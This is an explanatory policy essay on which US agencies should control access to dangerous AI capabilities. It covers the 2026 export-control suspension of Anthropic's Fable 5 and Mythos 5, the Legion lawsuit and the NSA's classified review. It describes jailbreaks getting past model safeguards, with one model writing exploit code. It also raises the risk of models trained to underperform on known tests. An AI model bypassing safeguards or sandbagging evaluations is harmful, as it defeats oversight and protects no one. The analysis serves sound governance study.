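# Which government agencies should control access to dangerous AI capabilities?

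## What is being controlled, and who could control it?

Artificial intelligence companies sell access to models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models can also help users break into computer networks, and may help with making biological weapons. The gatekeeper is the body that decides when companies release such models and who may use them. In the United States, the company that made the model was the gatekeeper until recently, but governments have begun to take part in these decisions. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, a part in a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off public access to two models made by Anthropic. Congress had passed no law making either agency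 the gatekeeper. Whether the gatekeeper should be a security agency, a commerce department or a safety regulator depends first on what it is supposed to control.

### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this makes the term a moving benchmark. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though its capabilities haven't changed. So a rule about frontier models will cover different models from a rule about models that can attack a bank's network, and the difference will grow over time. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA designates a "covered frontier model" by its advanced cyber capabilities, so the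 rule is based on what a model can do, despite the word "frontier".

Earlier proposals often used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to control. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, object that better algorithms let smaller models catch up with larger ones. A model may also become dangerous after release, when someone trains it further on a narrow set of examples or connects it to other software.

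Cyber and biological capabilities cause most of the concern because a single user could do great damage with either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that reports of AI misuse in cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed. The evidence on biology is weaker. Several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The models can write laboratory instructions and help with experiments that fail. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, nobody knows how much this raises the real risk, since practical barriers to producing such a weapon remain.

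Guha and colleagues put the sceptical case more sharply, finding that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers to ChatGPT's on how to start a pandemic. The comparison is dated because it concerned much weaker models than today's, and an encyclopaedia cannot tell a user why an experiment failed. But how much a model adds to what a person could get anyway is still an important question, and the answer affects which agency should control access. If attackers lack laboratories and raw materials, an agency that controls those may prevent more harm than one that controls the models. Malicious code needs no laboratory, so an agency trying to prevent cyberattacks has fewer places to intervene.

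Safeguards are measures a developer uses to restrict access to a capability. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, run a separate program (a classifier) that screens questions and answers, or limit some functions to selected customers. Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). That is the company's own figure, and a user who is refused can try again. People can still get around safeguards with cleverly written prompts, as heise online reports in *AI Safety Report 2026*, and open-weight models are particularly vulnerable. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy without permission, and no agency can recall the copies once they have spread.

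Access is hard to control because defenders and researchers need the same capabilities as attackers. A hospital's technicians and an extortionist could both use a model to find a flaw in the hospital's software. Their requests may also look the same, in which case a classifier that blocks one will block the other. Executive Order 14409 directs that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities be given access to covered frontier models where appropriate, because they have networks to defend. In biology, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, and screening by the firms that supply materials and synthesis. It also warns that too much secrecy obstructs public-health preparedness and independent safety research. Denying everyone access would therefore also harm people, though the number harmed is harder to count.

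### The powers of a gatekeeper

"Control" covers at least six separate powers:

- Testing a model, to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold.
- Approving its release, which means deciding whether the company may offer it at all and under what conditions.
- Admitting users to a capability that is closed to the public. Organisations that get in early go by the name of trusted partners.
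- Suspending a model that people already use.
- Punishing violations, by fines, prosecution or the loss of a permission.
- Hearing appeals from a developer whose model the agency has blocked, or from a user it has turned away.

One agency need not hold all of these powers. Testing requires engineers, computers and the developer's cooperation, while punishment requires investigators and rules of evidence. An agency that tests without the power to suspend depends on the goodwill of the company it has criticised, and an agency that has that power but does no testing must rely on someone else's findings. Appeals are of little use if the official who made the decision also hears them.

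American arrangements in 2026 cover only parts of this list. Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government develops a classified process for testing cyber capabilities and may help developers choose trusted partners. The order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who objects to a decision would have to look for such a right in other laws.

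### Notification, registration, licensing and approval

The legal form of a power matters about as much as what it covers. Under notification, a company tells the government what it is about to do and then goes ahead. The 2026 order sets up a similar but voluntary arrangement, in which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a major developer may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

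Registration requires a company to make itself or its product known to an agency before doing business, but does not require either to meet a standard. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registration for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, a model's size, the sources of its training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered, so an agency that learned of a serious danger could rapidly halt the model's use by suspending its registration. A government could therefore have the power to suspend models without having the power to approve them, but suspension would not stop people who ignore the law from using copies they already have.

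Under licensing, an activity is illegal until the agency permits it. Guha and colleagues describe licensing as involving significant review and deliberation before the agency grants a licence. Some licences depend on fixed criteria, such as an examination and a background check, while others, including export licences, are left to the agency's discretion in each case. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) distinguished a licence to deploy a frontier model from a licence to develop one. They argued that requiring only a deployment licence might be inadequate because a model could be stolen or leaked before its launch.

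Approval regulation controls a particular product, which its maker may not sell until experiments on it have satisfied the regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how this works for aircraft. A manufacturer proposes a design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and formally applies for approval. The agency and the manufacturer then design tests, and prototypes are tested on the ground and in the air under a wide range of conditions. Once the FAA verifies that the results meet federal rules, the manufacturer may produce and sell the aircraft. This procedure relies on a shared idea of what an aircraft is for. Guha and colleagues doubt that the procedure would transfer easily to AI, because a general-purpose model has no single task to test it against and its developer keeps updating it after launch.

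These names don't reliably describe what an agency does. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing their costs and benefits, so the registration is effectively a licence. Conner argues that the voluntary framework of 2026 has likewise become licensing in practice. He writes for an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but he is right to judge the framework by what happens when a company declines.

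### The candidate agencies

The security group has three members. The NSA gathers foreign communications and protects classified and military systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies. In October 2026 President Trump appointed the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI.

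The Commerce Department contains two bodies with very different powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports and can refuse a licence. The department's centre for testing AI models, CAISSI (called CAISI until the autumn of 2026), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government. CAISSI evaluates cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release.

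The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are relevant mainly as templates for a new agency or for new powers in an existing one, since none of them decides on the release of general-purpose AI models.

| Agency | Legal duty or assigned task | Main tool | Usual clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Foreign signals intelligence; protection of national security systems | Classified analysis and testing | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, White House |
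| CISA | Defence of civilian federal networks; help for infrastructure | Binding directives to federal agencies, advice to others | Civilian agencies, states, utilities, hospitals |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | Priorities and budgets | President, National Security Council |
| BIS | Export control for national security and foreign policy | Export licences | Manufacturers and exporters |
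| CAISI | Evaluation of AI models; support for voluntary standards | Voluntary testing agreements | AI developers |
| FDA | Safety and effectiveness of medicines | Approval before sale | Makers of drugs and devices |
| NRC | Public safety in civilian nuclear activity | Licences for reactors and materials | Power companies and other users of nuclear material |
| FAA | Safety of civil aviation | Certification of aircraft | Aircraft makers, airlines, pilots |

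Enforcement agencies, whose main work is to investigate and punish, overlap with these groups. BIS has investigators as well as licensing officers, and the FDA can inspect factories and seize products. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime whichever agency wrote the rule about the model, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, helps lead the new Force. Officials don't always use the penalties available to them. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample violated federal reporting requirements. The violations could have cost thousands of dollars a day, but officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health shied away from punishing anyone.

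### Why the mandate matters

Two agencies can read the same test results and reach opposite decisions, without either of them making a mistake. Suppose that a model is either dangerous, in which case its release causes harm H, or safe, in which case it brings benefit B. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous. The expected gain from release is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

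Suppose the benefit B is 50 and the harm H is 1,000. Both numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. An agency that counted both in full would release any model below a limit of 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. If an agency's duties and clients led it to count only a fifth of the benefit, its limit would fall to 10/1,010, or about 1.0%. If it counted all of the benefit but only a fifth of the harm, its limit would rise to 50/250, or 20%.

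The first and third agencies would release a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, but the second would not. At 10%, only the third would release it. More testing helps when it moves the probability close to zero or well above 20%, because all three agencies then agree. Between 1% and 20%, the choice of agency can decide the outcome, and developers often say only that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

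The calculation leaves out a lot. Many models are both useful and dangerous. An agency can also choose something between approval and refusal, such as admitting vetted users first or waiting for another test, and refusal achieves less if a rival is about to publish a similar model. Some people would reject averaging when the harm is an irreversible catastrophe. The formula also doesn't show which agency has which bias. A security agency might be more cautious, but it might also want the capability for its own operations.

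### Five tests for a gatekeeper

Any candidate for any of the six powers faces the same five tests.

1. Technical knowledge. Can the agency find out what a model does without taking the developer's word for it? Hadfield notes that the people who know most about these systems work inside the companies, bound to secrecy.
2. Legal power. Has Congress given the agency authority to make the decision and enforce it, or does it rely on consent or on a statute written for something else?
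3. Conflicting duties. Does another part of the agency's work pull on its judgement? CAISI, for instance, evaluates American models and also has the task of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.
4. Openness to challenge. Can a developer or a rejected user see the reasons and take them to someone independent? The NRC offers public comment and hearings in its reactor licensing. A classified benchmark is much harder to argue with.
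5. Burden on legitimate users. How long do defenders and researchers wait, what must they hand over, and who gives up before applying? A large bank can hire lawyers to get itself admitted. A rural hospital with one technician probably cannot, and its network needs defending just as much.

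## What happened when the Commerce Department closed two models?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, a more capable model that only selected organisations could use, and added safeguards to stop people using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Customers had Fable 5 for three days, as Thubron recounts in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Then the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

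### From the launch to the shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, and thought that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually, so it also monitored use of the model and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

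Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and about 24 hours of hurried government activity followed. It ended when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide the two models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

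Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic mentions no deadline and says the order took effect immediately. Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Mondaq reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

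### What the government and the company say

An anonymous senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as a last resort, according to the Atlantic Council. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

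Anthropic replied that Lutnick's letter contained no specific national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. In its view, the report showed a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

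These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since officials may have pleaded with the company for hours and still sent a letter without reasons. Both sides accept that someone got past the safeguards but disagree about how much that mattered. Anthropic's first statement was a little too reassuring on this point. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Still, if other models could do the same, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new.

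Officials may still have had reason to worry. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards, so they needed to know whether the same method would give anyone with an ordinary account access to Mythos 5's abilities. Finding easy flaws can't answer that question. Someone would have had to try the method on harder targets, and neither side has published such a test.

Rasser lists other facts that remain unpublished, including the technical details of Amazon's claims, whether any third party validated them, and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The Commerce Department did not release the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on 16 June. According to the National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Nobody outside the government knows how bad a jailbreak has to be before officials will close a model.

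### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had determined that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he listed those partners in an annex (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed closed. On the same day OpenAI limited its own new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had suspended a model already on sale and chosen who could use another.

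Rasser says the suspension of Fable 5 ended on 30 June, after 18 days, while the Atlantic Council says it ended on 1 July, after 19. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department lifted the controls on 30 June and users got the model back the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI, the department's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well the model would resist others. The new safeguards also made Fable 5 less useful. It now passes some routine work, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

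Lutnick set out other terms in the letter lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated in private, which leaves other developers without guidance. For example, a competitor preparing a launch can't find out what coordinating with the government would require.

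### The legal tool, step by step

Lutnick's order combined four elements of export law.

1. **The statute.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over the export of dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. One provision lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.
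2. **The end-use control.** BIS can require a licence because of what a foreign buyer might do with an item. Lutnick cited a rule against "military-intelligence" uses, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
3. **The "is informed" letter.** BIS can impose the requirement by privately informing one company, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. It did this to the chipmaker Nvidia in April 2025, to restrict sales of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its own stock-market filing was the only public record.
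4. **The deemed export.** If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California can therefore "export" a design to India by showing it to an Indian colleague at the next desk.

Each element existed before June 2026. The combination was new, and two parts of it are open to dispute.

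One objection to the order is its breadth. The end-use rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to Canadians and Britons as well. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' abilities supports a concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

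The other dispute is about whether using a model counts as an export at all. A customer in Toronto types a question, a computer in the United States runs the model, and an answer comes back. The model itself stays where it was. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights**, another name for a model's trained parameters. They fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them. A control on weights would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the safeguards.
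- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model's answer helped someone build a controlled cyber weapon, the answer might itself be technology. Lutnick, however, imposed the requirement on the two models and identified no such item.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted in practice, and it has the weakest support in earlier rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of software is not an export when the provider transfers no technology or source code.

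The government has a case. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Enough access to a model might therefore amount to a transfer of the technology.

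The Harvard Law Review compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, the version that computers run. This is so even though an expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code. So the possibility of laborious extraction shouldn't turn access to a model into a release either. The analogy isn't perfect, because distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, and a court might care about that. But distillation takes a massive number of questions, so it would be odd to treat a single question as a release just because distillation is possible.

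The department's position is also weakened by a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. BIS wouldn't need the bill if it already had that power, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. Under the existing rules, the better argument is that ordinary use of Fable 5 was not an export. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he too found it far from clear that remote use is an export.

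The Commerce Department could have used another rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of advanced closed models on the control list, under a worldwide licence requirement. The National Law Review found that the rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the Trump administration had only announced it would stop enforcing it, although several accounts of the June order treat it as repealed. Reviving the rule would at least have meant relying on a published standard, but it would not have covered customers, who have no access to the weights.

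### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic did not go to court over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to cancel the order.

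According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion also made two broader arguments.

Legion's emergency-powers argument concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Mayer Brown lists only two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter, neither of them this act, so Legion presumably attacked it to stop the government from falling back on it. A provision of the act called the Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. This argument is easier to accept when the answer is a legal memo than when it is working attack code.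 The Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers the act an even weaker basis for the order than export law.

Legion's other argument relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Legion argued that Congress had never clearly authorised the executive to decide who may use AI models. The government could have replied that Congress plainly authorised export controls and that the order applied only to foreigners. But that reply works only if using a model is an export, so the court would probably have had to address that dispute anyway.

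Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency may shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No judge ruled on that question, so the Commerce Department could send a similar letter to another developer, and whoever sued would have to start again. A suspension that lasts less than three weeks is likely to end before any court can rule on it.

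### Why export law does little about published models

Lutnick's letter had an immediate effect because Anthropic could turn the models off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because people in many countries already hold copies. A licence requirement imposed on the developer after publication would come too late to stop that transfer.

The Biden-era rule applied only to closed weights, and Reddie explains that nobody can in practice contain a model's global distribution after publication. The Export Administration Regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. These have to come before copies spread, for instance when a developer buys chips to train a model or decides whether to publish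 it.

Foreign developers make the problem harder. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights. CAISI judged another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. These results don't show that the Chinese models are as good as the American ones at attacking networks. But if the gap in cyber capability is also only months, closing an American model delays attackers by months at most, and legitimate customers who lose access can switch to models that no American agency can shut down.

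### The case against the five tests

The department did worst on technical knowledge and openness. Evaluating models is not BIS's main job, and the finding that led to the order came from a private company, Amazon. The department also had evaluators at CAISI, who already tested Anthropic's models under an agreement, but there is no public evidence that they checked Amazon's claim before Lutnick signed the order. Officials published no evidence for the order and, according to Anthropic, gave the company only verbal evidence.

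The evidence on the department's legal power is mixed. It got a large company to obey within hours, which no agency could have done under the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. But that order had given Commerce only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, as the Brennan Center points out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The department's authority under export law is also doubtful, for the reasons above.

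The role of conflicting duties is harder to judge, because the most obvious pressure came from outside the department. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. A federal judge ruled the label unlawful on 27 August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves retaliation, since the jailbreak was real and a company close to Anthropic had reported it. The government published no reasons for the order, so outsiders could not judge whether it was retaliation.

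The order placed a very heavy burden on legitimate users. By Anthropic's count, it recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was still testing, as did organisations that used them to find and fix flaws in their own networks.

### The tool, the agency and the officials

Some of these faults came from the statute and would also have appeared if any other agency, such as the NSA or a health regulator, had applied it. Export law sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger here. The order barred a Canadian programmer writing legal software but left an American criminal free to continue. Tech Policy Press adds that the controls were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas people use a hosted model continuously and from everywhere.

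BIS's own weakness was its lack of expertise in evaluating models. Hiring more engineers or requiring BIS to wait for CAISI's findings could fix that without moving the power to another department.

The remaining faults resulted from the department's own choices. Export law did not require a deadline as short as the one reported, or silence about the reasons after Bloomberg had printed the letter. Lutnick's second letter shows that the department could write exemptions for named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. If he had included them on 12 June, critical users might have kept Mythos 5, and all of Anthropic's engineers could have worked on the repair. Officials may have feared that any delay would let attackers in. That could justify acting before explaining, but the department never fully explained its reasons.

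Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The Atlantic Council proposes that BIS restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. To suspend public access in an emergency, the government would also need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. It would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. Requiring ongoing harm is too strict, because officials could not close a dangerous model until attacks had begun. Rasser would instead let a new agency open a 72-hour review of any credible and acute threat, followed by a temporary order. The agency would then have to confirm the threat in writing within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

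## What does a security agency bring to the job, and what does it cost?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department closed Anthropic's models. The order gave the NSA a more deliberate role, in which its director judges a new model's cyber capabilities before the developer releases it. The NSA knows things about attackers that no civilian regulator does. But it works in secret, attacks computers as well as defending them, and belongs to a department that buys AI models for war.

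### Who does what under the order

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead for the tests and the Treasury as the lead for the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers take part.

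The review has four parts.

1. **Testing.** Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They share the results with developers "as appropriate".
2. **Designation.** The NSA's director determines when a model is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. Commerce, which has its own model testers, is not on this list.
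3. **Early access.** The developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes as more than an entire product cycle. Section 3 sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.
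4. **Trusted partners.** The government and the developer choose them together.

The last clause of section 3 disclaims any mandatory licensing, but it covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. So Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not violate the order when he used export law against Anthropic ten days later.

### The unpublished framework

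Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. The White House was still keeping it secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its launch.

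Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports some of the framework's contents. Companies can submit closed models, which the government reviews under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

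The government loses little by exempting open-weight models after release, because no agency could recall the copies anyway. But if the framework includes only closed models, as Axios reports, it leaves out open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

A government request can limit a model's release even without a framework, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The report came twelve days after the limited release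 began and more than three weeks before the framework was due.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the early users as trusted entities vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's announcement makes a weaker claim, that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. If officials could remove names from the list of partners, they were deciding who could use the model rather than just being notified by OpenAI.

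The announcement also did not name the agency behind the request. The preview is therefore poor evidence of how well the NSA tests models, or even that it tested this one. These accounts also do not explain what officials learned between 26 June and 8 July that made a broad launch acceptable.

The public does not know which later models have gone through the review. As long as the framework is secret, a smooth launch could mean that officials cleared the model, they found it below the threshold, or the developer never submitted it.

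### Is this licensing?

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the steps add up, because officials now set the standards, influence who gets a model early and decide when everyone else may have it. He is sure OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI's own launch. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects milder pressure, because when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, joining tends to become the expected standard of care, and companies that stay out risk their reputations.

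The reply is that companies remain free to refuse, because the order contains no penalty for refusing and a developer doesn't break it by launching without a review. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay to stay on good terms with a government it sells to. The export order against Anthropic followed a reported jailbreak in a model already on sale, so it doesn't show that officials punish developers for skipping the review. Conner himself concedes that the export order may have been legitimate.

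This is not legally licensing, then, but a developer that refuses takes a risk, because it can't know whether officials will do nothing or use another statute against it. A licensing law could treat developers better by giving them published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Without these, favouritism would be hard to detect. Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines them holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The public would have no obvious way to find out if either happened.

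### What the NSA can offer

The best reason to involve the NSA is that it knows what attackers are trying to do. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that controls pumps at a waterworks. A civilian tester can report that the flaw is serious, but an NSA analyst may also know that a foreign military unit has spent a year trying to get into those pumps and needs only such a flaw to succeed. The same test result would justify a much more urgent response. Or the analyst might know that attackers have had the technique for years, in which case withholding the model would achieve little.

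NSA staff also break into foreign networks, so they can tell a practical attack from one that only looks plausible. Settling the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak required this kind of judgement, and such staff could have tried the method on harder targets.

Testing an unreleased model safely requires secure buildings and staff with security clearances, because foreign intelligence services would like to steal the model and testers may need to compare its output with classified attack methods. The NSA already has both, so it could start sooner than a new regulator. In a 5 June memorandum, Trump directed the agency's AI Security Center and other national security bodies to help developers protect their technology. Officials had until October to create a partnership for sharing threat intelligence and jointly attacking models to find weaknesses, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

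The agency's resources are limited, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order provided no new funding and left unclear who has the resources to develop the benchmark. It also warns that malicious actors may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

All these advantages concern testing and advice, so the NSA could give its findings to another agency and let that agency make the decision, provided it had enough cleared staff to understand them.

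### Standards that nobody can contest

Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. The public also can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can comment on federal standards. Foreign developers may face objections from their own governments if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to do badly on the test without making it safer. Published questions might also reveal which weaknesses American officials worry about most. The White House withheld the whole framework, but these reasons justify withholding only the questions. The government could publish the kinds of capability it tests for, how long it takes to decide and the name of the official who hears objections without helping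 an attacker.

Calling the review voluntary also makes it harder to challenge in court. If courts treated a model or its answers as protected speech, compulsory licensing would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. But a company that agrees to a request has no order it can easily ask a judge to cancel, and a developer hoping for a quick launch has little reason to sue the officials reviewing its model.

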